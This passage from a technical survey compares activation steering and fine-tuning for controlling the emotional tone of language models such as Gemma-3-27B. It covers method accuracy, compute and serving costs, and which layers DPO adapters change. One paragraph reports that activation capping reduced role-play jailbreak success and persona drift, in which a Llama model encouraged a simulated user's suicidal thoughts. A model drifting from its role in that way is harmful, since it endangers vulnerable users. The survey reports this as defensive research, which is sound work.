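Each d is a direction, called a feature, and each f is the amount of that feature present. The network is called sparse because most of these amounts are zero. Ideally, each feature represents something a person can recognise, so a developer can see which features make up a steering vector and leave out unwanted ones.

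In *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) started from human word-association data. For joy, they collected up to ten related words, such as "joyful" and "joyous", and recorded which features those words activated in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. They later combined emotion-specific features into steering vectors.

Finding features that respond only to emotion was harder. In Gemma, the English words for 26 emotions together activated 8,249 features, about half of the dictionary. Many of these probably respond to ordinary properties of the words, so there is good reason to steer with fewer of them. The researchers picked layer 9 because the autoencoder reconstructed activations most accurately there. That makes the features more reliable, but layer 9 may not be the best place to change the model's tone.

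Difference of means is the easiest of these methods to set up and check. A sparse autoencoder is worth the extra work mainly when one already exists for the model, or when the developer needs to know what else the vector contains. Probes are trained to detect an emotion rather than produce it, which is a less obvious problem.

### Why an accurate probe may steer badly

A probe can use any information that helps it classify texts, even if the model doesn't use it to predict the next word. In the worked example, a probe that used only the third number would classify all four texts correctly, because that number is 5 in the joyful texts and 1 in the neutral ones. If the score for "wonderful" depended only on the first number, the probe would be just as accurate, but adding to the third number would leave the probability of "wonderful" at 27%.

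A probe can also learn the vocabulary that goes with an emotion. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) tested this with stories about 12 emotions, written under a ban on naming the emotion. Its classifier used only averages of fixed word vectors, which give a word the same numbers in every sentence. It identified the right emotion for 41% to 51% of stories, versus 8% for random guessing. If a sadness probe mostly detects words about funerals, steering with it might produce more mentions of funerals instead of a sadder tone.

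This result weakens the argument that accurate detection reveals emotion concepts inside a model. It doesn't explain away steering experiments, in which researchers change the activations and observe a change in behaviour.

Even when a probe finds a direction that affects the output, the text may be unusable. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* describes a test in which researchers gave Llama-3-70B the prompt "Write one sentence" while shifting its activations along a direction between anger and joy. Both edits used directions from probes that separated these two emotions, so the probes' accuracy gave no reason to expect either edit to work better.

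Three people rated the sentences from 1 to 10 for positive tone and for coherence. The joy edit scored 7.9 for tone and 8.7 for coherence. The anger edit scored 1.1 for tone, extremely negative as intended, but only 2.5 for coherence. About 40% of the recognisable words in the angry sentences were swear words.

The paper suggests that the anger edit may have pushed activations outside the range that occurred in training, or that safety training may have weakened the model's representations of negative emotion. The researchers used the same strength for both emotions, so a weaker edit might have produced readable anger. They also tried to reach anger through a neutral direction. This produced a few more real words, but the raters found the sentences no more coherent.

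### Which tokens and layers to edit

Activation addition changes only a few positions near the start of the prompt. Niranjan and colleagues add their vector to the last 15 tokens of the prompt. These edits can still influence the reply through the key-value cache. Yong and colleagues instead add the vector at every step of generation.

Editing selected tokens can also direct an emotion at one part of a text. Anthropic's researchers asked Claude to choose between pairs of activities and added an emotion vector only to the words that described certain activities. Across many choices, the "blissful" vector raised the edited activities by 212 points on a chess-style rating, while "hostile" lowered them by 303. Editing both options in every pair would have made any change in preference much harder to see.

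Edits at several layers add up because the residual stream carries each one forward. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* edited three layers, chosen where the probe's accuracy rose most sharply, and reports that steering a large fraction of the layers always produced incoherent text. Jeong edited every layer with much smaller additions and often got readable text. If 24 layers each added 2% of the activation's length, and the layers themselves didn't change the edit, the total would be about half the activation's length. An edit's strength is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many layers were edited.

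Most of these methods use the same strength for every token they edit. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) compared a model's activations with and without a steering prompt, on responses the model had written under that prompt. The prompt had a strong effect at some tokens and almost none at others. A constant edit may therefore strongly change activations at tokens that a good prompt would barely affect.

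They built a replacement that calculates a strength for each token from its activation:

strength = α × max(w · h + b, 0)

When w · h + b is negative, the token gets no edit. Training sets w, b and the steering vector so that the edited activations, or the text they lead to, resemble those that prompting produces. The best versions beat other steering methods on three benchmarks, especially when only coherent text was compared. The experiments covered instructions and traits such as sycophancy, so they don't show that the same advantage holds for affect.

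Yong and colleagues vary the strength of emotion edits by scenario. They train a small adapter to choose a strength from the context, then multiply that strength by the length of the current activation. They intend this to add more emotion to a personal conversation than to a factual question. The adapter makes the method more complicated for the developer because it needs its own training.

### Editing only outside a set range

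Activation capping leaves the model alone until an activation moves too far in an unwanted direction. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, developed it to stop persona drift, in which a chatbot gradually stops behaving like its usual assistant character. Their rule for a minimum is

h → h − v × min(v · h − τ, 0)

Here v has length 1, v · h measures how far the activation h points along v, and τ is the lowest value allowed. If v · h is above τ, the subtracted term is zero and nothing changes. If v · h is below τ, the edit raises it to τ.

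In the worked example, h has a value of 0.6 along the joy direction. Setting a minimum of 1.6 would raise it by one unit, the same as the constant edit at strength 1. The minimum would leave an activation already at 3 unchanged, while the constant edit would raise it to 4.

Lu and colleagues set τ to the 25th percentile of measurements from 912,000 responses in which models acted as the normal assistant or played other roles. This value was close to the assistant's average. Capping one layer had too little effect, so they capped 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B at every token.

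Capping reduced harmful responses to role-play jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The researchers used these same measures to choose the layers and the threshold, so a fresh test might show somewhat weaker results. In a separate conversation, Llama drifted from its assistant role and encouraged a simulated user's suicidal thoughts, and capping reduced this drift.

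To limit distress, a developer would need to set a maximum instead of a minimum by replacing "min" with "max" in the formula. Such a cap could leave a recipe unchanged and act automatically, only after Gemma's distress signal had risen. But Lu and colleagues studied persona drift and tested capping on Qwen and Llama, so it is unknown whether a cap would stop Gemma's spirals.

Anthropic found that Claude's emotion vectors follow whichever emotion is relevant at that point in the text, including a user's or a fictional character's, so capping distress at every token might also make the model worse at recognising that a user is upset or at writing a grieving character. Capping only the tokens of the model's own replies would protect its reading of the user's messages, but would still affect how it writes a character's grief.

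## What each method costs to prepare and to run

Fine-tuning Gemma-3-27B and editing its activations take similar amounts of compute to prepare. Training a LoRA adapter takes minutes on one modern GPU. A steering vector needs no training, but a developer may have to generate thousands of trial replies to find a good layer and strength. The methods differ more once the model has to serve many users who want different settings.

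### Operations per token

The compute needed to prepare either method depends mainly on N, the number of parameters in the model. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) lists 25.6 billion parameters in the layers of the 27B model and 1.4 billion in its token embedding table, so N is 27 billion.

**Extracting a vector takes about 2N operations per token.** The model only has to read the example texts, doing one multiplication and one addition per weight for each token. For Gemma, that makes 54 billion operations per token. Attention to earlier tokens adds less than 2% for texts of 3,000 tokens. The developer can stop the computation at the layer that supplies the vector, so a vector from two-thirds of the way up takes about 1.3N operations per token.

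**SFT with a LoRA adapter takes about 4N FLOPs per training token for a model with N parameters.** Running the model on the text takes 2N, and computing how each layer's output affected the loss takes another 2N. Ordinary fine-tuning takes a further 2N to compute how to change each weight, but LoRA skips this step because it freezes the original weights. The adapter's own matrices add 2% or 3%.

**DPO with a LoRA adapter takes about 6N FLOPs per token.** Training takes 4N, as in SFT. DPO also needs the untrained model's probabilities, which take another 2N for a forward pass with the adapter switched off. Both responses in each pair go through all of these passes.

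### The Gemma recipes

To turn these rates into a total, we need the length of the training examples. Soligo and colleagues took 74% of their DPO pairs from the third turn of a conversation, so most examples include two earlier attempts at the puzzle as well as the response. We assume 3,000 tokens per example, which is probably too high for the SFT run, where nearly half the examples were ordinary instruction data.

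The SFT run processed 1,150 examples twice, or 6.9 million tokens. The DPO run then processed 280 × 2 × 3,000 tokens, or 1.68 million.

An Nvidia H100, a common data-centre GPU, peaks at nearly one quadrillion 16-bit operations per second. Training rarely gets close to that, so we assume a sustained speed of 0.4 quadrillion.

| Task on Gemma-3-27B | Tokens | Operations per token | Total operations | Time on one H100 |
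|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector from the 280 DPO pairs | 1.68 million | 2N | 91 quadrillion | 4 minutes |
| DPO | 1.68 million | 6N | 272 quadrillion | 11 minutes |
| SFT | 6.9 million | 4N | 745 quadrillion | 31 minutes |

These times could easily be wrong by a factor of two, since they leave out model loading and GPU idle time. But even if DPO took half an hour, it would cost only $1.50 at a rental price of $3 an hour. SFT cost nearly three times as much as DPO and, in this case, didn't work.

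Extracting a vector takes a third as much compute as DPO on the same data, but a vector method that uses more data can take more. Anthropic's method uses about 205,000 stories. If each is 150 tokens long, processing them all with Gemma would take 1,660 quadrillion operations, about six times as many as the DPO run. This would produce 171 emotion vectors, at about 24 seconds each.

Some methods train the vector instead of subtracting averages. *Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) reports that one of these, ReFT-r1, requires about 666 trillion operations per concept, which would take under two seconds on the same assumptions. The paper's speed tests used models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, so the figure may not apply to a model as large as Gemma-3-27B.

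### The costs usually left out

Fine-tuning also requires training examples. Soligo and colleagues took the frustrated half of each DPO pair from evaluations they had already run, so only the calm halves required extra work. For those, they generated new conversations and kept only the calm ones.

The share of conversations that passed is not reported. If it was one in five, Gemma had to generate 1,400 conversations to get 280 calm ones. At 2,500 tokens each, that would take 189 quadrillion operations, about 70% as many as the training run. A judge model would also have to score around 4,200 responses.

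Testing also takes a lot of computation. If the 4,000 test responses from each model averaged 1,000 tokens, one round of testing required 216 quadrillion operations, about four-fifths as many as the DPO run. The open-ended conversations with Claude, about 50 for each model, required more computation on top of that.

With editing, the developer has to find a layer and a strength that work. A fairly modest search might try 10 layers and 8 strengths, with 100 prompts for each combination and replies of 500 tokens:

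10 × 8 × 100 × 500 = 4 million tokens

At 2N operations per token, the search needs 216 quadrillion operations. So before deployment, a method that needs no training can use about as much compute as the DPO run.

Generating the replies would probably also take longer than training. A GPU can process all the tokens of a training text at once, but when it generates a reply it has to finish each token before starting the next. This leaves much of its capacity idle unless it generates many replies in parallel. At 1,000 tokens per second in total, 4 million tokens take 67 minutes. A judge then has to read 8,000 replies, and people should check some of them because the judge may not notice that a strongly edited reply has become repetitive.

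Fine-tuning also has settings to search, including the learning rate, the adapter's rank and the constant β in DPO. Each new combination requires another training run and another round of tests. Nine DPO runs would take nearly two hours, not counting the tests. Developers can avoid most of the search for either method by using a published fine-tuning recipe or a published vector with a known layer and strength.

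A smaller search may be enough for editing. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced AUSteer, which edits at most 100 individual numbers in the model's activations instead of whole vectors. On Llama-2-7B, a full search raised average accuracy on five reasoning and mathematics tasks from 56.0% to 61.3%. A search with 100 examples reached 61.0%, and for one of the tasks it took about five minutes on an H100.

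Savings this large would be harder to achieve for affect, because emotional tone needs longer replies and a judge, whereas Feng and colleagues' reasoning tasks have short answers that a program can mark. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) proposes another way to save, by predicting whether an edit will work before the model has finished the reply. According to the paper, results depend heavily on the edit's strength, and a single strength often suits some inputs badly, so developers can't simply skip the search for a good one.

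### Memory and storage

Extracting a vector takes no more memory than running the model. Feng and colleagues measured 18 GB of memory use for Gemma-2-9B, both when they collected activations and when the model answered questions. Llama-3.3-70B, compressed to 4 bits per weight, needed 40 GB for each task.

Training a model takes more memory than running it. Gemma-3-27B's weights take up 54 GB at two bytes each. For each weight being trained, the usual optimiser also stores a gradient and two running averages, which together take about 10 bytes. Training all 27 billion weights therefore takes about another 270 GB. LoRA avoids most of this because it trains far fewer weights.

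The number of parameters trained depends on the model's dimensions. According to a configuration file that a user posted on Hugging Face, Gemma has 62 layers, a residual stream 5,376 numbers wide and feed-forward blocks 21,504 wide. It has 32 attention heads for queries and 16 each for keys and values. Each head is 128 wide, so the total width is 4,096 for queries and 2,048 each for keys and values.

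An adapter of rank r on a matrix with a inputs and b outputs contains r × (a + b) numbers. Soligo and colleagues adapted seven matrices in each layer:

| Matrices | Inputs + outputs | Number per layer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query and attention output | 5,376 + 4,096 = 9,472 | 2 | 18,944 |
| Key and value | 5,376 + 2,048 = 7,424 | 2 | 14,848 |
| Feed-forward | 5,376 + 21,504 = 26,880 | 3 | 80,640 |

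The totals add up to 114,432. Multiplying by the rank of 64 gives 7.3 million numbers per layer, or 454 million across 62 layers. At two bytes per number, the adapter takes up 908 MB, 1.7% of the model's size.

Its gradients and running averages need another 4.5 GB. The GPU also has to store activations for the backward pass, which take about 2 GB per 3,000-token example if it keeps only the input to each layer and recomputes the rest. With this method, the whole run should just fit on an H100 with 80 GB of memory. Recomputing adds 2N operations per token, so DPO would take about 15 minutes instead of 11.

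A steering vector for one layer contains 5,376 numbers and takes up 11 kB. The adapter is about 84,000 times larger. Vectors for all 171 of Anthropic's emotions would fit in less than 2 MB for a model of Gemma's width, while 171 full adapters would need 155 GB. Adapting fewer layers narrows the gap. Soligo and colleagues found that adapters on layers 30 to 35 alone worked nearly as well, and those would take up 88 MB.

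A calm version of Gemma adds 908 MB to the 54 GB model. That is negligible for one version, but it adds up for a company that wants a different tone for each of several hundred characters.

### What the extra operations cost at run time

The blog post *On representation steering* (Zhengxuan Wu, 2025) compares the resources needed to run prompts, vectors and adapters. Wu argues that researchers shouldn't promote steering for its low resource use without comparing it with a prompt, which also uses very little. His argument is sound, but several of his numbers are wrong.

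The post uses a typical 7-billion-parameter model as its example but sets the width of the keys and values to 64, a plausible width for a single attention head. In a standard model of that size, the keys and values are 4,096 wide across all heads, so the post understates the computation needed to attend to a prompt by a factor of 64. It also leaves the feed-forward layers out of the model's normal computation, although they contain most of the weights. This makes any added computation look larger relative to the total than it is, which partly offsets the first error.

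The text and the table also give different overheads for a 50-token prompt in a 16,384-token context. The text gives 0.0001%, the table gives 0.008%, and the post's formula gives 0.014%.

With the widths and feed-forward layers corrected, a 100-token prompt in a 4,096-token context adds about 0.3% to the operations needed for each new token, rather than the 0.06% given in the table. A 400-token prompt adds about 1.3%.

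The same calculation for Gemma-3-27B has to allow for its unusual attention. Only 10 of its 62 layers look back over the whole conversation. The other 52 see just the last 1,024 tokens, so once the conversation is longer than that, they no longer read a prompt at the beginning. In a 4,096-token context, Gemma needs about 55.6 billion operations per new token, and each method adds the following:

| Method | Extra operations per new token | Extra memory |
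|---|---|---|
| 100-token prompt | 0.03% | 8 MB per conversation |
| Vector at one layer | 0.00001% | 11 kB |
| Rank-64 adapter, kept separate | 1.6% | 908 MB |
| Rank-64 adapter, merged | 0 | 0 |

The model must also process the prompt before it can start its reply. Processing 100 prompt tokens takes as many operations as generating 100 tokens, but it is much faster because the GPU can process the prompt tokens together. If every user has the same prompt, the engine can process it once and reuse the result.

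On these figures, saving compute is not a good reason to choose a vector over a prompt. A prompt uses thousands of times more compute than a vector, but it still uses almost none.

### Measured delays

Operation counts are a poor predictor of delay. To write one token for one user, the GPU has to read all 54 GB of Gemma's weights from memory. An H100 reads about 3,350 GB per second, so this takes at least 16 milliseconds. The GPU could perform more than a hundred times as many operations as the token needs in that time, so a little extra arithmetic adds no noticeable delay.

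A separate adapter adds two small multiplications for each of 434 matrices, 868 in all, and each takes time to start. At 5 microseconds each, these starts would add 4.3 milliseconds per token, or 27%, even though the adapter increases the number of operations by only 1.6%. Well-designed software combines many of these steps. An edit at one layer adds a single step, so it should cause almost no delay unless the software around it is slow.

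Feng and colleagues timed three methods of editing Gemma-2-9B on an H100, using seven sets of test questions. ITI adds vectors to the outputs of selected attention heads, and SADI scales selected activations according to the input.

| Method | Preparation | Time to answer all questions | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | none | 53 min 12 s | |
| ITI | 18 min 39 s | 59 min 29 s | 12% |
| SADI | 14 min 41 s | 55 min 5 s | 4% |
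| AUSteer | 14 min 41 s | 54 min 41 s | 3% |

None of the methods needed more than the 18 GB that the unedited model used. On the compressed Llama-3.3-70B, AUSteer increased the time for one set of questions by about 4%, from 226 to 234 seconds.

The paper describes AUSteer as having the lowest overhead, but it beat SADI by only 24 seconds in 55 minutes, and their average times per question differ by about as much as repeated runs of the same method do. ITI adds clearly more delay. The comparison doesn't include the simplest edit, which adds a constant vector to the residual stream at one layer. The questions also weren't about emotion. The subject shouldn't affect speed much, but the length of the replies could.

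Other measured delays vary widely. In *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025), ordinary activation steering raised the time per token from about 10 milliseconds to 15 on an H100 serving one request, and the gap grew with 16 requests at once. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) reports that a constant vector slowed generation by only 0% to 3% in two small diffusion language models, which refine a whole text over many passes instead of writing it token by token. Editing through a sparse autoencoder slowed generation more, by 5% to 51%, because the software has to convert activations into the autoencoder's features and back.

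The 5-millisecond delay probably comes from the code that interrupts the model to make the edit, since adding a few thousand numbers takes far less time than that. A developer can improve that code. If the interruption takes a fixed amount of time, it will matter less for a large model, which spends longer on each token.

*KV Cache Steering* avoids the interruptions by editing the stored keys and values once, after the model has read the prompt. The model then ran at almost the same speed as without the edit. The detailed tests used science questions, so they don't show whether one edit at the start would maintain an emotional tone throughout a long reply.

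More elaborate edits can be slow even with well-optimised code because they require extra computation. *Beyond Steering Vector* trains a network to calculate the edit, so the developer doesn't have to prepare a vector for every concept. The network is equivalent to an extra transformer layer and runs in several steps for each token. The paper estimates that, even after optimisation, this will add 25–30% to the time per token for a 2-billion-parameter model and 18–22% for a 9-billion-parameter model.

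Even a small slowdown in generation can outweigh the time saved in preparation. Under the earlier assumptions, DPO takes about 450 seconds longer than extracting a vector from the same data. If an edit makes generation 3% slower and a merged adapter doesn't, the slowdown cancels that saving after about four hours of continuous use on one GPU. A busy service would reach that point on its first day, but a researcher who wants to test twenty emotions for an hour would probably save time by using vectors.

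### Removing the delay

To merge an adapter, the developer calculates sBA once for each adapted matrix and adds it to W. The merged matrix has the same shape as W, so the model runs as fast as the original. For Gemma's adapter, merging takes about as many operations as generating 60 tokens.

A merged adapter applies to everyone who uses that copy of the model. To offer the original as well, the operator needs a second 54 GB copy or has to keep the adapter separate. Merging can also lose some of the training, because 16-bit weights can't record very small changes. Merging into a compressed model loses even more. Google's 4-bit version of Gemma-3-27B takes up only 14.1 GB, but its weights can take so few values that many of the adapter's changes would disappear. It is better to merge into the 16-bit weights, compress the result, and test it again.

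Developers can do something similar with a constant steering vector. Suppose the last step in a layer multiplies its input x by a matrix W, adds a fixed list of numbers b, called a bias, and adds the result to the residual stream:

new h = h + Wx + b

Replacing b with b + αv gives

new h = h + Wx + b + αv

Adding a fixed vector to a layer's bias is the same as adding it to the hidden state h at every token. If the layer already has a bias, the edit adds no operations and no delay. The edited model file can run on ordinary software, without extra code to change h during inference.

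The trick works only if nothing comes between the bias and the residual stream, but Gemma 3 has a normalisation step there. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* says that the model normalises both before and after its attention and feed-forward blocks. The second normalisation divides the block's output by its typical size before that output is added to the residual stream.

For example, suppose a block's output is (2, 2, 2, 2). Its typical size, the square root of the average squared value, is 2, so normalising it gives (1, 1, 1, 1). A bias of (1, 0, 0, 0) changes the output to (3, 2, 2, 2), which normalises to about (1.31, 0.87, 0.87, 0.87). The first number rises by 0.31 instead of 1, and the others fall. If the original output is (20, 20, 20, 20), the same bias raises the first number by only 0.04. The strength of the edit would therefore vary from token to token for reasons unrelated to emotion.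 To avoid this on Gemma, the developer would have to change the model's code to add the vector after the normalisation.

Folding also removes most of the reasons to use a vector. The operator can no longer change the strength for one user or switch the edit off for one turn, and the edit applies to every token, including those in the user's messages. Folding works only for constant edits, because a cap or a variable-strength edit depends on the current activation, which a fixed bias can't respond to.

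### Many users at once

Services process many conversations together so that the GPU can read each weight once and use it for all of them. This works best when every conversation uses the same weights. A merged adapter or a folded vector causes no difficulty as long as everyone wants the same tone.

Suppose one user wants a cheerful tutor, another wants a calm one, and a third wants no change. With vectors, the engine adds a different αv to the tokens from each conversation. The arithmetic is trivial, but the engine joins tokens from different conversations into one long batch, so the software has to track which tokens belong to which conversation. *vLLM plugin for interacting with activations during inference* describes a tool that does this. Each request carries its own steering vectors, and the plugin looks up where that request begins and ends in the batch before editing its activations.

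Engines can also apply a different adapter to each conversation, but every adapter in use has to be in the GPU's memory. An 80 GB GPU has 26 GB left after loading Gemma-3-27B, enough for 28 full rank-64 adapters if it stored nothing else. The key-value cache has to fit in the same space, so in practice the GPU could hold far fewer adapters. Fifty vectors, by contrast, take up about half a megabyte.

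The software that serves models quickly wasn't built for this kind of editing. vLLM, a widely used open-source engine, gains speed partly by fixing the sequence of operations in advance. Ko and Chen (2026), two IBM researchers, say that vLLM gives developers too little access to the model's internal states for activation steering, and they released a plug-in to provide that access. vLLM's own documentation now lists a feature for extracting hidden states, another name for activations. That would help someone collect data for a vector, but not edit activations.

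*EasySteer* (Xu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) describes a steering system built on vLLM and reports that it runs 10.8 to 22.3 times faster than earlier steering tools. Because the comparison is with other steering tools, it doesn't measure how much speed a service already running on vLLM would lose by adding edits. An operator would need to measure that loss on its own model, with as many simultaneous users as it expects.

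Very large models complicate editing further because the operator has to split each layer across several GPUs. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to add vectors during this split computation without processing the text a second time or giving up the key-value cache.

### Changing the setting during a conversation

An operator might want to edit only when a conversation starts to go wrong, for example by adding a calm vector after a user's third rejection. The edit affects only the tokens that the model processes from then on. The cached keys and values for earlier tokens don't change, so the model still attends to keys and values computed without the vector.

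Berg and Kaiser found that an edit left only in the cache can change a model's later choices, so turning an edit's strength down to zero may not end its influence on affect. Turning the strength up partway through may also have less effect than using that strength from the start.

The operator can clear the cache and have the model reread the conversation under the new setting. For a 3,000-token conversation with Gemma, that takes 162 trillion operations, or about 0.4 seconds. Most users would accept this delay once, but it would be wasteful if the strength changed at every turn. An edit to a layer's output doesn't affect the keys and values in that layer or earlier ones, so the engine could keep those. To restart from the edited layer, it would need to have saved the residual stream there, which takes 11 kB per token, or about 2% of the memory the full cache requires.

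Clearing the cache also leaves any distressed replies in the conversation, where they can still feed the spiral.

Engines also save time by caching the keys and values for text that many users share, such as a long set of instructions before every conversation. If the edit applies to those instructions, the engine has to store a separate copy for each edit strength, or it may give one user keys and values calculated for another. Editing only the model's replies avoids this, because the keys and values for the instructions are then the same for everyone.

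Switching adapters mid-conversation also leaves old keys and values in the cache. Operators are less likely to have this problem, since they usually choose an adapter at the start and keep it.

### Who can use each method

Anyone with the model's weights and suitable hardware can use either method. Some companies offer fine-tuning of their closed models as a service, in which the customer uploads examples and the company trains and runs the model. Editing requires access to activations during generation, which customers who can only send and receive text don't have.

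A fine-tuned model is also easier to share than a vector. Once merged, it is an ordinary model file that runs on any engine that supports the original. A vector is a much smaller file, but the recipient also needs software that can apply it and must know the layer, the strength and which tokens to edit. If any of these settings is wrong, the model may still write fluently, and the only sign of the mistake may be that its tone hasn't changed.

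## Where the effects of fine-tuning land

The DPO adapters that calmed Gemma changed matrices in all 62 of its layers. Changing fewer layers might have been enough, and the number of changed layers doesn't show how much of Gemma's other behaviour changed. Training can alter millions of weights that make no difference to tone, and a change in a few layers can affect replies on subjects absent from the training data. Researchers therefore have to measure separately which weights changed, which layers produce the effect, and which behaviours changed.

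### Which weights change?

Most counts of changed weights come from models trained for mathematics, coding or general assistance, and none of those below concerns affect. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared published models before and after training. SFT left 6% to 15% of the weights unchanged. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model on rewards or preferences and which they take to include DPO, left 68.5% to 96% unchanged. Of the two models trained with DPO, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters kept 81% of its weights unchanged and one with 70 billion kept 95%. The changed weights were spread across nearly every matrix in every layer.

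The choice between SFT and DPO may matter less than where the training text comes from. SFT on correct answers a model had written itself left about 90% of its weights unchanged, while DPO on text unlike the model's own left under 8% unchanged. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that a model needs only small changes to learn from text it already gives a high probability.

Later papers suggest that many weights appear unchanged because of rounding. Most models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits, so very small changes are lost. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that each step of reinforcement learning computed a change for about 99% of the weights, yet about 99% kept the same 16-bit value afterwards. A weight of 0.02, for example,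 has to move by about 0.00008 before its stored value changes. At the learning rate they used, one step moves it by about 0.000003, so it would need about 26 steps in the same direction. *RL's Razor* (2025) reports that the same training with 32-bit weights gave identical performance but did not leave a large share of the weights unchanged.

In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recounted unchanged weights with a test that allows for rounding. SFT still left fewer weights unchanged (0.6% to 18.8%) than reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers (36% to 92%). Five separate runs from the same starting model also changed the same weights more often than chance would predict, so rounding isn't the whole explanation.

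Researchers also disagree about where the changes land. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that they concentrate in the intermediate layers after both SFT and reinforcement learning, but Mukherjee and colleagues found them spread evenly across layers. The papers examined different models, and each count depends on the threshold below which the researchers ignored a change.

These counts don't apply to Gemma's adapters. Each number in the product BA is a sum of 64 terms and is almost never exactly zero, so before rounding, an adapter changes nearly every weight in the matrices it is attached to. But the change has a rank of at most 64, which is 1% to 3% of the maximum for Gemma's matrices. In the study by Mukherjee and colleagues, full DPO training changed few weights, but the change reached over 99% of the maximum rank. Full DPO training and DPO with an adapter could therefore make a model equally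 calm while changing its weights in very different patterns.

Changed weights are also a poor guide to side effects. *RL's Razor* compared several predictors of how much earlier ability a model loses in training. The size of the weight changes was a much worse predictor than how far the model's output probabilities had moved on the new task. A developer who wants to know what a calming adapter has disturbed will learn more by comparing replies than weights.

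### Which layers matter?

Soligo and colleagues tested the layers directly by repeating the DPO training with adapters in only some. They began with the last five layers and worked backwards, then tried small groups near the middle. To save time, they collected 100 samples per evaluation instead of repeating the full set of 4,000 responses.

| Layers with adapters | Effect on expressed frustration |
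|---|---|
| Last 20 | Not enough |
| Last 30 | Close to training all layers |
| 20 to 25 only | Effective, but slightly less so than the best groups |
| 25 to 30 only | Nearly as good as all layers |
| 30 to 35 only | Nearly as good as all layers |
| 35 to 40 only | Effective, but slightly less so than the best groups |
| Groups between 40 and 50 | Little |

Training all 62 layers worked, but training a few was enough. Adapters in only layers 25 to 30, or only layers 30 to 35, kept the mean frustration score below 1.1 in every evaluation. Reassuring prompts had only lowered the mean for three-turn puzzles to 2.

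No single small group of layers was essential either. Training layers 25 to 30 worked without training layers 30 to 35, and vice versa. Testing whether the middle of the model as a whole is necessary would require training every layer except the middle ones. The researchers did only part of that test, by training the last 20 layers.

The failure of the last 20 layers is more likely due to their position than to a lack of capacity. At rank 64, adapters in 20 layers contain about 146 million trainable numbers, more than three times as many as adapters in layers 30 to 35. By layer 42, the model may already have determined much of the tone, and fewer layers remain in which to change it. A higher learning rate might have helped the later layers, though. With so few samples, the small differences between neighbouring groups could also be due to chance.

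Studies of other behaviours also find that training a few layers can be enough. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma-3-12B to prefer risky or safe options without telling it which was which, then tested whether it could describe its own preference. An adapter in a single layer, roughly between layers 20 and 30, did as well as adapters in every layer. In another task, where the model had to infer a hidden arithmetic function from examples and describe it, the best single layer was layer 2. Adapters in all layers barely worked, probably because they overfitted the training examples. The best layer to train therefore depends on the behaviour, and training more layers can make the result worse.

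Soligo and colleagues take the layer results for Gemma's distress as evidence that DPO changed the model's internal emotional states. They argue that if training had only taught the model to use calmer words, adapters near the output should have been enough. This argument is reasonable but not decisive, because the middle layers may also determine the style of a response, such as whether it takes the form of an apology or a methodical list. A purely stylistic change would then need those layers too.

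### Did internal distress fall too?

The researchers identified about 1,200 tokens in Gemma's vocabulary that describe anger, surprise, disgust, joy, fear or sadness, the six basic emotions in the psychologist Paul Ekman's scheme. They then converted the residual stream at a given layer into a score for every possible next token, a step Gemma normally performs only after its last layer.

Raw scores are hard to compare, since some words score higher than others in any text. The researchers therefore standardised each one against 500 samples of ordinary conversation:

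standardised score = (score − usual mean) / usual standard deviation

If "miserable" has an average score of 4 and a standard deviation of 2, a score of 7 becomes (7 − 4) / 2 = 1.5. The sadness reading at that point in the text is the average of these adjusted scores over all the sadness words. Because all the scores tended to rise and fall together, the researchers also subtracted the part that random words shared when they took readings over a whole conversation.

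Researchers tracked anger and sadness in layers 30 to 40 over one puzzle conversation of about 12,000 tokens. In the original Gemma, the anger reading averaged 0.6 standard deviations above normal by the end of the first turn. By the end of the conversation, when the text had broken down into rows of sad faces, sadness had replaced anger. When the researchers ran the same text through the DPO model, neither reading rose above 0.2.

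A second test averaged measurements from 12 highly frustrated conversations at three points: 20 to 40 tokens before the first emotional expression, the 20 tokens just before it, and the final 20 tokens. In the original Gemma, every emotion except joy was above normal, especially in the central layers. This was true even before any emotion had appeared in the text. The peak fell from about 1.5 standard deviations in the original to 0.5 in the DPO model.

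The comparison is stronger because the researchers tested both models on the same text. If they had tested each model on its own replies, lower readings could have reflected calmer wording. Using the same text also answers part of the objection in *World Properties without World Models* that a successful emotion reading may come from the text's vocabulary. Vocabulary might explain why both models had raised readings, but not why the DPO model's were lower.

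A more serious problem is that the measure isn't fully separate from expression. It estimates how strongly an intermediate activation points towards emotion words as the next token. DPO makes frustrated responses, which contain such words, less probable, so it could lower the readings by moving activations away from words such as "frustrated" while another representation of the same state stayed active. The readings before the first outburst show that the measure picks up more than the word the model is about to write, but they don't rule this out.

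The measure may also miss emotion in the earlier layers. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (Hollowell, 2026) extracted vectors for 171 emotions from six Gemma 2 models and checked how highly each vector ranked its own emotion word among 256,000 possible tokens. In the models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, the typical word was in the top 10,000 from the first layer. In both 27-billion-parameter models, it stayed outside the top 10,000 until layer 23 of 46, then entered in a single step.

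Gemma 3 is a different generation, but if it behaves similarly, emotion words become readable around layer 31. Layers 30 to 40 would then be a sensible place to take readings, while low readings in the first half of the model would be little evidence of whether distress was present. That would weaken Soligo and colleagues' claim that DPO suppressed negative emotion at every depth. The depth at which emotion words become readable might also help explain why adapters around layers 25 to 35 work so well, although nobody has tested that link.

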